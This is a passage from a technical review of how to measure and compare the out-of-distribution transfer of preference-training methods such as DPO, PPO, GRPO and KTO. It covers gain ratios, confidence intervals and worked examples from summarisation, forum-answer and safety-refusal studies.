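- The change in head-to-head win rate is H(T) − H(S), where H(D) is the share of prompts in D for which the scorer prefers A's output to B's.

A gain ratio of 1 means that the model improved as much on the target data as on the source data, and 0 means that none of the gain transferred. For toxicity, where lower scores are better, each gain is the baseline model's score minus the trained model's score.

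The target score and the gap do not involve a baseline, so neither can show what the training contributed.

### A worked example

The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's win rates against the human references in the Reddit-to-news test by Karouzos and colleagues, and the gains over the base model calculated from those win rates. The DPO, GRPO and PPO models all started from the SFT model.

| Model | Source win rate | Target win rate | Gap | Source gain | Target gain | Ratio |
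|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | – | – | – |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 14.60 | 20.11 | 1.38 |
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 44.90 | 42.13 | 0.94 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 17.60 | 42.82 | 2.43 |
| PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | −0.67 | 43.73 | not meaningful |

GRPO has a smaller gap than DPO because it did much worse on Reddit, while the two models' scores on news are less than a point apart. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless interpret DPO's gap, which is more than eight times GRPO's, as over-specialisation to the source data.

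The base model already had a gap of 29.01 before any training. The trained model's gap is the baseline's gap plus the difference between the two gains:

gap(A) = gap(B) + source gain − target gain

For DPO this is 29.01 + 44.90 − 42.13 = 31.78, so alignment training added only 2.77 points to the gap.

The result also depends on the baseline, so a ratio always needs a named baseline. Compared with the SFT model, DPO gained 30.30 points on Reddit and 22.02 on news. That is a ratio of 0.73, so about a quarter of the gain from the preference stage alone did not transfer. The 0.94 ratio is higher because it includes the gain from SFT, which was larger on news than on Reddit.

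PPO's negative gap combines a gain on news with a loss on Reddit, so it can be mistaken for perfect transfer. PPO scored 23.62 points higher than the SFT model on news, but it lowered the Reddit score from the SFT model's 59.57 to 44.30, slightly below the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues partly attribute the negative gap to forgetting.

### Why scores on two datasets are not directly comparable

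Each win rate in the table compares the model with a different set of human summaries: Reddit users' own on the source data and news highlights on the target data. In the logistic formula used earlier to correct for length, the chance of beating a reference is

P(win) = σ( u_model − u_reference )

where u stands for quality. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the references on one dataset. Its win rate there is 50%. If it writes equally good summaries on another dataset, where the references are one unit worse, its win rate is 73%. The gap is then −23 points, although the model's quality has not changed.

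*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports that the choice of reference model affected an evaluation's reliability about as much as the choice of judge did. Very strong and very weak references skewed the win rates. The paper advises against using a separate reference when there is a natural baseline. In a transfer test, the natural baseline is the model before the training stage being tested.

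Research on image classifiers has dealt with the same problem. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used test sets whose labels people had thoroughly checked, so an ideal classifier should do about equally well on the original and shifted test sets. An ideal summariser would not necessarily do about equally well on Reddit summaries and news highlights.

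Even when two test sets are comparable, a model can have a smaller gap between its scores on them and still do worse on both. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered images. On one set of video frames, these classifiers were on average 6.7 points more accurate than their scores on the standard test predicted. But the ones built on ResNet-50, a common network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the frames than the same network without the special training. Their gap was smaller because they had lost even more accuracy on the standard images.

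### Separating a hard target from poor transfer

A large gap may simply mean that the target data are harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate the two explanations by also training a model on the target data. Let SS be the score of a model trained and tested on the source, ST the score of that model on the target, and TT the score of a model trained and tested on the target. Then

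SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT)

The left side is the ordinary gap. The target drop, TT − ST, is the shortfall compared with a model trained for the target, and SS − TT is the difference in difficulty.

In their example, a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on each of two others. A model trained on the first of those other domains scores 80 there, and a model trained on the second scores 70. The original model drops 15 points on both domains, but it scores five points below the model trained on the first and five points above the model trained on the second.

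Calderon and colleagues measured over 14,000 such shifts across seven tasks, including summarising Reddit posts from five groups of forums. For fine-tuned summarisers, the difference in difficulty explained 95% of the variation in the gap. Part of that relationship is built in because both quantities include SS. But a model's score on a new group of forums also correlated much more strongly with TT (0.77) than with SS (0.06), so the source score barely predicted the target score.

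Applying the method to Llama-3.1-8B shows that a low starting score does not fully explain the gap between Reddit and news. Karouzos and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on news summaries, which gave it a news win rate of 54.90. The Reddit-trained SFT model's gap of 23.50 points therefore divides into a target drop of 18.83 and a difference in difficulty of 4.67. Training on Reddit raised the news win rate 20 points above the base model's (the transferred gain), and training on news would have raised it nearly 19 points more (the target drop). Calculating the target drop requires training data from the target domain, so it often can't be done.

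### The change in head-to-head win rate

Comparing the trained model directly with the baseline requires no references. The scorer compares the two models' outputs on source prompts, then on target prompts, then on even less familiar data if the tester has any. If the trained model's win rate rises across these sets, its advantage grows as the data becomes less familiar.

This measure can show differences that the gap does not show. When Kirk and colleagues moved from their source instructions to AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions from other datasets, the SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 models had about the same gap, but the head-to-head win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 against SFT rose by about 3.5 points each. Kirk and colleagues conclude that testers need several measures.

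However, the head-to-head win rate only measures how the trained model compares with the baseline. If both models get much worse on the target data but the baseline drops further, the trained model's win rate still rises. The tester therefore also needs each model's separate scores.

It can also fall when the transferred gain looks large. If the judge's choices followed the logistic formula, the win rates in the worked example would imply that the DPO model beats the SFT model on 86% of Reddit posts but only 71% of news articles. Comparing the two models directly would show whether this is true.

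### How the scale changes the ratio

Win rates cannot exceed 100%, which makes gains near the top look small. Under the logistic formula, going from 80% to 90% takes twice as much extra quality as going from 50% to 60%. Log-odds correct for this:

log-odds(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

A model's log-odds of winning equal u_model − u_reference, so subtracting the baseline's log-odds on the same dataset cancels u_reference. DPO's log-odds gain over SFT is 1.80 on Reddit and 0.90 on news, a ratio of 0.50 instead of 0.73. The ratio is lower mainly because DPO's Reddit score was close to the ceiling.

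Image research offers some support for this scale. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) reports that source and target accuracy lie close to a straight line across many classifiers when both are converted to log-odds. The same may not be true of summaries. Percentage points are easier to understand and make a better main result, but a tester should also report the log-odds ratio when any score is above about 80% or below about 20%.

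Percentage changes in a win rate are best avoided, because the same four win rates give different pictures of transfer depending on whether the change is calculated from wins or losses. DPO increased the SFT model's wins by 51% on Reddit and 61% on news, which makes it look as if more than the whole gain transferred. It also cut the losses by 75% on Reddit and 34% on news, which makes it look as if less than half of the gain transferred.

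For toxicity, relative reductions make more sense than absolute ones because zero is a natural goal. The results for DExperts, which combines GPT-2 with a toxic and a non-toxic model, show how the two measures differ. Lu and colleagues report that toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.128 on web text and from 0.610 to 0.156 on story prompts.

| Measure | Web text | Story prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
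| Absolute reduction | 0.392 | 0.454 | 1.16 |
| Relative reduction | 75.4% | 74.4% | 0.99 |

Measured by absolute reduction, the method appears to have worked better on stories, but the stories had more toxicity to remove. The absolute reduction is still useful for estimating how many prompts will stop producing toxic text. Relative reductions become unreliable when the baseline is low, since a fall from 2% to 1% counts as a 50% reduction.

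### When the ratio breaks down

The ratio is useful only when there is a clear gain on the source data. PPO's gain over the base model was −0.67 points on the source data and 43.73 on the target data, so its ratio is −65, which has no useful meaning. PPLM, which steers GPT-2 with a classifier, has a similar problem. It reduced toxicity probability by 0.002 on web text and 0.020 on story prompts, so its ratio is 10, although it barely worked on either.

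The ratio can also look good when training lowers both scores. A five-point drop in the source score and a four-point drop in the target score give a ratio of 0.8. The tester should therefore always report both gains beside the ratio, and omit the ratio if the interval for the source gain includes zero.

### The margin of error on a win rate

Scores vary with the choice of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. The standard error of a win rate p from n prompts is then

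SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. For a win rate of 58% from 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 points and the margin is about 4.3 points. Karouzos and colleagues do not give intervals for their win rates. If each came from 500 prompts, the news scores of DPO, GRPO and PPO, which differ by at most 1.6 points, would be indistinguishable.

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes between accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark and accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. A claim about transfer to news requires the second, which has wider uncertainty intervals. Even these intervals apply only to articles like those in the test set.

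### Comparing models prompt by prompt

Both models should receive the same prompts. For each prompt, the tester subtracts the baseline's score from the trained model's. The average of these differences d is the gain, and its standard error is

SE(gain) = √( Var(d) / n )

Suppose that, on 500 articles, the SFT model beats the reference 180 times and the DPO model beats it 290 times, a gain of 22 points. The DPO model won on 160 articles where the SFT model lost, and lost on 50 where the SFT model won. The variance of the paired differences is 210/500 − 0.22², or 0.37, which gives a 95% margin of error of 5.3 points. Treating the two win rates as independent would give 6.0. Pairing the results requires no extra evaluations, and it reduces the margin more when the models tend to succeed on the same prompts.

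Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, for many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Readers can use this to quickly check published results that have no confidence intervals. However, the rule comes from benchmarks of tasks such as coding and mathematics, so it is only a rough guide for judged summaries.

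Some of the noise comes from the models, which can write a good summary of an article on one attempt and a poor one on the next. Wang compared two training runs on 500 programming problems. The difference between them was not meaningful without pairing, but it was 1.7 standard errors with pairing and 3.5 after averaging five consecutive checkpoints.

A summarisation tester can get a similar benefit by generating several summaries per article and averaging their scores. In one of Miller's examples, sampling four answers per question halves the variance. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce variance, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions.

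Several outputs from one prompt do not count as separate prompts, and neither do translations of one prompt into 17 languages. For a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that standard errors were three times as large when the calculation grouped questions by passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

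### Intervals for the gap and the ratio

Source and target prompts are different, so pairing cannot reduce the noise between the two datasets. Their errors combine:

SE(source gain − target gain) = √( SE(source gain)² + SE(target gain)² )

With 500 prompts per dataset and no pairing, the 2.77 points that training added to DPO's gap would have a margin of error of about 7.4 points, so the data would be consistent with no change.

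For the ratio R, an approximation works when both gains are several times their standard errors:

SE(R) ≈ |R| · √( (SE(source gain)/source gain)² + (SE(target gain)/target gain)² )

Under the same assumptions, DPO's ratio over SFT is 0.73, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.96. GRPO's source gain over SFT is 3.0 points, smaller than its margin of 6.0, so its ratio of 7.6 should not be reported.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages but useful for more complicated quantities, and a ratio is one of these. The procedure is as follows:

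1. Draw source prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test. Do the same separately for target prompts.
2. Whenever a prompt is drawn, keep the scores of both models and of all outputs for that prompt together.
3. Calculate the two gains, the ratio and the gap from the new sample.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity is its interval.

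If some samples have a source gain close to zero, the ratios will vary widely, which is a sign to report only the gains.

### Several training runs

These intervals describe one trained model. Training again with the same data and settings but a different random seed, which controls things such as the order of the training examples, would produce a different model.

The difference between training runs can be much larger on target data than on source data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On data like the training set, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. One run may therefore not be enough,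 even when source scores are consistent.

Results from newer models also vary between training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually quote. Karouzos and colleagues fixed their seeds, which makes their experiment easier to repeat but does not show how much the results would vary with other seeds.

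The tester should calculate each seed's gain by comparing the DPO model with the SFT model it started from. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) does this for five seeds and finds that the gains differ between seeds by much less than the average gain. Suppose five runs gain 18, 24, 21, 26 and 21 points on news. The average is 22 and the standard deviation is 3.1. With so few runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the margin is 2.78 × 3.1/√5, or 3.8 points. This margin covers variation between runs on a fixed set of articles, and including variation between articles would widen it.

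### How many prompts to use

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of δ at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · Var(d) / δ²

With the variance of 0.37 from the paired example, detecting a five-point gain takes about 1,170 prompts. Detecting a five-point difference between the source and target gains takes about 2,330 prompts from each dataset, because both gains are uncertain. A test of 500 prompts can therefore show that a large gain transferred, but it will often miss a moderate loss in transfer. The held-out Reddit posts and the news test set are both large enough for the bigger test, so the main limit is the cost of scoring.

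### A template for reporting results

The table uses the DPO and SFT win rates from the worked example. Standard errors are in round brackets and 95% intervals are written in words. Both are calculated assuming 500 prompts per dataset and without pairing, which would require the scores for each prompt.

| | Source data | Target data |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and number of prompts | TL;DR, 500 | CNN/DailyMail, 500 |
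| Baseline: SFT on Reddit | 59.6% (2.2) | 36.1% (2.1) |
| Trained model: SFT and DPO on Reddit | 89.9% (1.3) | 58.1% (2.2) |
| Gain in points | 30.3, from 25.3 to 35.3 | 22.0, from 16.0 to 28.1 |

Below the table, the tester should give:

- the gain ratio with its interval, here 0.73, from 0.49 to 0.96, and the log-odds ratio, here 0.50
- the generalisation gap of both models, here 23.5 for SFT and 31.8 for DPO
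- the head-to-head win rate of the trained model against the baseline on each dataset
- the gains from every training run, with the number of seeds
- the scorer's version and instructions, the references, and the number of outputs per prompt
- for toxicity, both the absolute and the relative reduction

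## How training methods compare on new data

Models trained on preferences usually score higher on new data than models trained only with SFT. The ranking among preference methods is much less consistent. DPO beat PPO by ten percentage points on news articles in 2023, but the two scored almost the same in 2026.

### DPO and PPO on news articles

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO compared it with PPO in a small Reddit-to-news test. Both methods started from copies of the same SFT model, based on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and used Reddit summaries for training. The two resulting models then summarised CNN/DailyMail articles, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with the articles' highlights. The table shows the win rates at two sampling temperatures. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often.

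| Model | Reddit, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | about 61% | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 57% | 26% | 23% |

DPO's lead over PPO grew from four points on Reddit to ten on news. DPO's developers chose the two temperatures because they worked best on Reddit, so the news results did not influence the choice. They concluded only that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO, even though PPO also trains on Reddit prompts that have no preference labels.

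The test did not include the SFT model's score on news, so it cannot show how much either method improved on SFT. PPO might even have made the news summaries worse. GPT-4 may also underrate SFT summaries, which would exaggerate the gain from preference training. In a separate check on Reddit summaries, people preferred the SFT model's summary to PPO's in 43% of comparisons, but GPT-4 did so in only 32%.

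### Adding SFT and best-of-16

In 2024, Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO. They also used PPO's reward model to choose the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model. They used GPT-4 to compare all the outputs with human-written reference summaries.

Best-of-16 performed best on both Reddit and news, followed by RLHF and then SFT. All three did worse on news than on Reddit by about the same amount, so RLHF kept its advantage over SFT on news but did not increase it. Best-of-16 had the same drop as SFT, which fits the finding that the reward model stayed accurate on news.

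Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, an older family of models, at five sizes. This time they split the Reddit data itself into source and target in three ways, and scored the summaries with a LLaMA reward model. At the largest size, the three methods ranked in the same order on the target data in all three splits. The ranking therefore does not depend on one base model or on using GPT-4 as the judge.

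How the methods compare depends on the task. For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues tested existing models from AlpacaFarm, which had also trained LLaMA 7B with SFT and RLHF (using PPO). RLHF beat best-of-16 on every dataset. The gap between performance on familiar and new data was similar for SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 on AlpacaEval, but much smaller for RLHF on Sequential Instructions, where each prompt contains several steps. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow as the data become less familiar.

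Length is another possible reason. RLHF models tended to write longer answers, which are more likely to cover every step and may also look more thorough to the judge. Repeating the comparison with a length limit would help separate these explanations.

### Six methods and two base models

Karouzos and colleagues compared SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They used three pairs of source and target data:

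| Task | Source data | Target data | Average prompt length in tokens (source, target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Reddit posts | news articles | 310, 760 |
| Answering questions | an engineering forum | a cooking forum | 155, 120 |
| Safety | requests about cybercrime | requests about violence and physical harm | 26, 23 |

In the standard version, both SFT and the preference stage used only source data. DPO, KTO and ORPO also had a "direct" version that skipped SFT and started from the base model. All training used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. Each stage went through the data once, or four times for the safety task.

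DPO, GRPO and PPO each raised Llama's win rate on news to at least 22 points above the SFT model's. The three methods' win rates differed far more on Reddit.

The choice of base model had a large effect. The clearest example is a recipe that used SFT on news and then DPO on Reddit, although the news data were not entirely new because the SFT stage had already used news.

| Model | Reddit | News | Gap |
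|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Llama, after SFT and DPO | 67.8% | 56.8% | 11.0 |
| OLMo, base | 41.8% | 39.1% | 2.6 |
| OLMo, after SFT and DPO | 91.0% | 60.4% | 30.6 |

The gain on news was 1.8 times the gain on Reddit for Llama, but less than half the gain on Reddit for OLMo. This recipe would therefore appear to close the gap if a researcher tested only Llama, and to create one if they tested only OLMo. However, OLMo's SFT stage used a learning rate eight times as high as Llama's and a smaller batch size, so the difference may not come from the base model alone.

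### A small gap with no gain

Scores on the engineering and cooking forums were close, and Karouzos and colleagues describe this task as largely unaffected by the change of subject. They suggest that helpful answers have much the same qualities on both forums.

Training on engineering answers barely changed Llama's score on cooking questions. Its win rate against the human answers was 61.4% for the base model, 60.1% after SFT, and 61.5% after SFT and DPO. Because there was almost no gain, the small gap is not evidence of successful transfer. The judge may also have missed part of the problem, since the models did worse when it was told to consider the style of a cooking forum.

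The comparison between methods has a similar weakness, because Llama already did better on cooking than on engineering before any training, with a gap of −6.8 points. PPO had a gap of −8.2, and GRPO's gaps ranged from −6.7 to −7.8. Karouzos and colleagues suggest from these results that learning from newly generated answers makes a small change of subject easier to handle.

### From cybercrime to violence

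Karouzos and colleagues tested safety by using OpenAI's moderation endpoint to measure how often models responded safely to harmful requests. After SFT on cybercrime data, the models responded safely to 39% to 42% of requests about violence. Llama had started at 32.9% and OLMo at 48.2%, so Llama improved modestly and OLMo got worse. They conclude that refusal of cybercrime requests does not transfer to requests about violence.

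However, some of the models had hardly learned to refuse cybercrime requests either. GRPO with a reward model trained on the source data scored 43.9% on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence. The cybercrime score is at most eight points above either base model's, so there was little improvement to transfer.

Direct training on OLMo is a better test because it produced a clear source gain:

| OLMo-3-7B | Safe responses, cybercrime | Safe responses, violence | Gain on cybercrime | Gain on violence | Ratio |
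|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.9% | 48.2% | – | – | – |
| Direct DPO | 55.2% | 58.1% | 19.3 | 9.9 | 0.51 |
| Direct KTO | 74.5% | 76.5% | 38.6 | 28.3 | 0.73 |

Some of the improvement transferred to new data. KTO produced a larger gain than DPO on the source data, and a larger share of that gain transferred. Both models scored higher on violence than on cybercrime, but only because OLMo was already safer on violence before training.

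Karouzos and colleagues suggest that KTO did better because it treats each answer separately as desirable or undesirable. The labels came from PKU-SafeRLHF, where annotators had marked which of two answers was safer. When both answers were dangerous, SFT would still teach the model to imitate the safer one. This could explain why SFT did so little, but it does not fully explain KTO's advantage, because KTO would also treat that answer as desirable. The result comes from one training run on one base model, so it needs repeating before anyone chooses KTO for safety training.

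### Measuring safety and four other qualities

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) used the same safety dataset but kept only the training pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. They combined these with general instructions and trained LLaMA 7B using PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. Each method started from the same SFT model, and best-of-16 used the same reward model as PPO.

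The tests used held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and two other sets of harmful requests, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. The table shows how often each model gave harmful help at temperature 1, according to a Llama-3.1-70B judge. Percentages in brackets are reductions from the SFT model's rate.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (source) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
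| DPO | 1.5% (92%) | 11.0% (81%) | 2.4% (97%) |
| PPO | 5.2% (73%) | 17.9% (69%) | 2.0% (98%) |
| KTO | 4.0% (79%) | 28.6% (51%) | 34.3% (62%) |
| ORPO | 8.5% (56%) | 41.6% (28%) | 45.8% (50%) |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% (59%) | 45.3% (22%) | 73.9% (19%) |

DPO and PPO transferred well to both new sets. KTO looked slightly better than PPO on held-out source data, so a test on that data alone would have favoured KTO. On DataAdvisor, however, KTO was far worse than PPO, and the KTO-trained model gave harmful help in response to about a third of the requests.

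The improvement did not come from refusing every request. DPO wrongly refused at most 2.2% of harmless requests, and PPO at most 5.2%, a rate it reached at temperature 1.

The SFT model was trained only on general instructions, with no safety data. The reductions in the table therefore include the effect of adding safety data, and they do not show that SFT cannot teach refusal. The comparison between DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO is fairer because all four used the same combined dataset.

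The difference between PPO and best-of-16 is especially informative because they shared a reward model. Best-of-16 can only choose from what the SFT model writes. If each of the SFT model's answers to DataAdvisor requests independently had a 91.3% chance of being harmful, all 16 would be harmful for

0.913¹⁶ = 0.23

or 23% of requests. A reward model that always recognised a safe answer could then lower the rate to 23%, but the actual rate was 74%. Either the SFT model tended to give 16 harmful answers to the same request, or the reward model often failed to choose a safe one. The first explanation fits the effect of temperature. More varied sampling, at temperature 1 instead of 0.1, lowered the rate from 88% to 74%. But PPO's success does not rule out the second, because PPO could have learned to refuse on source prompts, where the reward model worked, and carried the habit over to new ones.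 Scoring all 16 answers for safety would settle the question.

Janiak and colleagues also measured factuality, which for instructions meant accuracy and completeness. They used the two instruction sets from Kirk and colleagues as target data, but did not find the same advantage for PPO. At temperature 1, PPO's factuality score fell by 18.8 points from the source data to AlpacaEval, compared with 13.5 for SFT and 10.3 for DPO. On Sequential Instructions, PPO's score fell by 2.2 points, while SFT's rose by 1.8 and DPO's by 8.5.

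Janiak and colleagues judged factuality alone, counted ties as successes and used different training data, so their results do not directly contradict those of Kirk and colleagues. But they do show that whether RLHF generalises better depends on the criterion used to judge the outputs. Janiak and colleagues also compared each test set's prompts with the SFT training prompts and found that Sequential Instructions differs mainly in difficulty, not in wording. RLHF's earlier advantage on that set may therefore show that RLHF helps with difficult instructions rather than with unfamiliar text.

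Even the result for DPO depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, DPO's factuality score fell by 14.6 points on AlpacaEval, slightly more than SFT's 14.1.

Responses were also rated for conciseness and for proactivity, which meant offering a safe alternative when refusing. DPO and KTO were often less concise than SFT, while PPO was more concise. DPO's extra length helped it offer alternatives but added unnecessary detail to ordinary answers. The judge agreed with people on only 63% of conciseness ratings, compared with 85% for proactivity, so small differences in conciseness mean little.

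Janiak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B write the reference answers for BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, then checked and corrected them by hand. The same model also served as the judge. If its scores were biased towards answers in its own style, the trained models would have scored lower only on the target data, making their gaps look larger. This could affect the proactivity scores, which compare an answer with the reference, but it is less of a concern for the rates of harmful help in the table.

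### The loss of variety

The fifth quality was diversity, which all three studies measured by generating 16 outputs for each prompt. Semantic diversity is one minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs of outputs. Syntactic diversity is the count of different words and phrases, corrected for length.

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries of the same post much less varied. It also made summaries of different posts somewhat more alike. Best-of-16 used the same reward model but did not make summaries of different posts more alike, so something in the PPO training must have contributed to that effect.

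Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on news articles. The table covers Llama models trained only on Reddit.

| Training | Semantic diversity | Syntactic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.63 |

Every preference method reduced both kinds of diversity, and among the models in the table, PPO has the lowest diversity on both measures. Karouzos and colleagues write that online reinforcement learning (PPO and GRPO) preserves diversity, which is true of their models trained on a larger model's summaries but not of PPO in the table. Janiak and colleagues also found that every alignment method except ORPO had lower semantic diversity than SFT.

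Part of the explanation may lie in the training objectives. *Retaining by Doing*, a 2025 paper on how models forget earlier skills, sets out the difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) shows that SFT minimises

KL(π* ‖ π) = Σ π*(y) log[ π*(y) / π(y) ]

where π is the model and π* is the distribution of good answers it should learn. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse, KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the reference model reweighted in favour of high-reward answers.

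Suppose π* is split evenly between two kinds of summary. If a model writes only the first kind, the SFT divergence is infinite, because π(y) is zero for summaries that π* contains. The reverse divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69. Reinforcement learning can therefore drop one of two equally good kinds of summary with a limited penalty. It doesn't have to, because both divergences are zero when the model matches π*.

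When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, both performance and the diversity of outputs for the same prompt fell. A stronger penalty might be expected to increase diversity, since it keeps the model closer to the more varied SFT model, and they had no explanation for the result.

Low diversity between attempts may not matter for a tool that writes one summary of each article. It matters more for stories, or when the user wants several different answers to choose from.

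### The case that offline methods are brittle

DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline methods, which learn from answers collected before training. Karouzos and colleagues argue that these methods specialise too much in the source data. The preference pairs stay the same throughout training, so each step strengthens whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones. For Reddit summaries, these differences could include habits that are useless for summarising news. PPO and GRPO instead learn from answers the model has just written. Those answers change as the model changes, while the KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

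The paper's main evidence is the gap between results on Reddit and on news. On Llama, the gap was 31.8 points for DPO, 25.7 for ORPO and 38.0 for direct KTO, compared with 3.8 for GRPO. OLMo is stronger evidence because it had almost no gap before training and a gap of 30.6 points after SFT on news and DPO on Reddit.

The news scores suggest the opposite. DPO's news score on Llama was within 1.6 points of GRPO's and PPO's, so a user who needs news summaries would have little reason to avoid it, and one who also needs Reddit summaries would clearly prefer it. The earlier calculation showed that most of DPO's gap already existed in the base model. ORPO's gap was smaller than the base model's 29.0, so it is weak evidence of overfitting. Even OLMo gained 21 points on news.

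Karouzos and colleagues also write that DPO memorises source patterns. But its 89.9% win rate on Reddit is from held-out posts, so the model did not simply memorise the training posts. It learned something that worked on new Reddit posts but only partly on news. "Brittle" would fit better if the news score had fallen.

In the other studies too, neither online nor offline methods consistently transferred better. In the 2023 news test, DPO, an offline method, had a smaller gap than PPO, an online one. In the safety tests by Janiak and colleagues, DPO transferred about as well as PPO, but KTO and ORPO, which are also offline, did much worse.

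### Fresh samples, the KL penalty and unstable training

Online methods may outperform offline ones simply because fresh answers cover more possibilities. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) tested this by saving all the data from an online run, shuffling it, and giving it to an offline algorithm. In the original order, the offline algorithm would have repeated the online run step by step. With the order shuffled, it did little better than with ordinary offline data. Wider coverage alone therefore cannot explain the online advantage, and the timing of the answers seems to matter too. But the experiment measured overall performance, so it does not show that fresh answers improve transfer.

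Another idea is that online methods change the model less. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared four methods on science questions:

- GRPO learns from fresh answers, including bad ones.
- 1–0 Reinforce learns from fresh answers but only from the good ones.
- SimPO learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers.
- SFT learns from fixed good answers only.

GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce matched the performance of the other two methods with a much smaller KL divergence from the base model. This held with and without bad examples, so the fresh answers were probably the reason. The KL divergence also predicted how much of its earlier abilities the model lost.

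This result may not apply to DPO. Unlike SimPO, DPO limits how far the model changes by comparing it with a reference model at every step. When DPO's developers trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, they found the opposite pattern, with DPO earning more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence.

Forgetting is also different from poor transfer. Llama's DPO model summarised news far better than the base model, so it had not forgotten how to do it. PPO was the method that lost some skill at summarising Reddit posts, even though it learned from fresh answers.

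The strength of the KL penalty can change the result of a comparison. Janiak and colleagues adjusted PPO's penalty to keep the KL divergence below 6, because wrongful refusals rose steeply above that level. With a weaker penalty, PPO might have looked safer on harmful requests but less useful on harmless ones.

Llama trained with PPO did better on news than on Reddit, an odd result most likely caused by unstable training. Karouzos and colleagues partly blame the instability, which they think made the model forget some of what it had learned from Reddit. DPO's developers also found problems with PPO. On Reddit, its win rate could drop to the level of the untrained GPT-J at high sampling temperatures, while DPO's changed much less. A public PPO model trained on a dialogue dataset did no better than its base model at any setting they tried. Repeating the training with different seeds would show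 whether a poor PPO result is typical of the method or specific to one run.

More recent work tries to give offline training some of the benefits of fresh answers. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) leaves SFT unchanged but uses sampling to make the fixed training answers more like the model's own. Applying this to Reddit summaries and testing on news would be a good way to check whether the source of the answers affects transfer, because the training algorithm would stay the same.

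It would also help to know which part of a new dataset causes the difficulty. *TPO* (2026) uses an artificial benchmark, based on texts labelled by emotion, to test DPO and several variants designed to withstand changes in the data. It changes the mix of topics, the wording of the prompts and the preferences separately, then all three together. To change the preferences, it mixes two reward functions:

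r_α = α r₁ + (1 − α) r₂

Changing α between training and testing changes what counts as a good answer while the prompts stay the same. A move from Reddit to news changes both at once. (One of the methods in this comparison has the abbreviation GRPO, but it is a version of DPO for groups of data and has nothing to do with the reinforcement learning algorithm.)

### What holds across the studies

Preference training has outperformed SFT with several base models and judges. It did so on summaries in the 2020, 2024 and 2026 experiments, and on refusals in Janiak and colleagues' work. The cooking questions are the main exception. The loss of variety is also consistent, although its size differs between methods.

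The order of DPO and PPO is not consistent:

| Target data | Base model | Judge | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, win rate (2023) | GPT-J | GPT-4 | 36% | 26% |
| News, win rate (2026) | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano | 58.1% | 59.7% |
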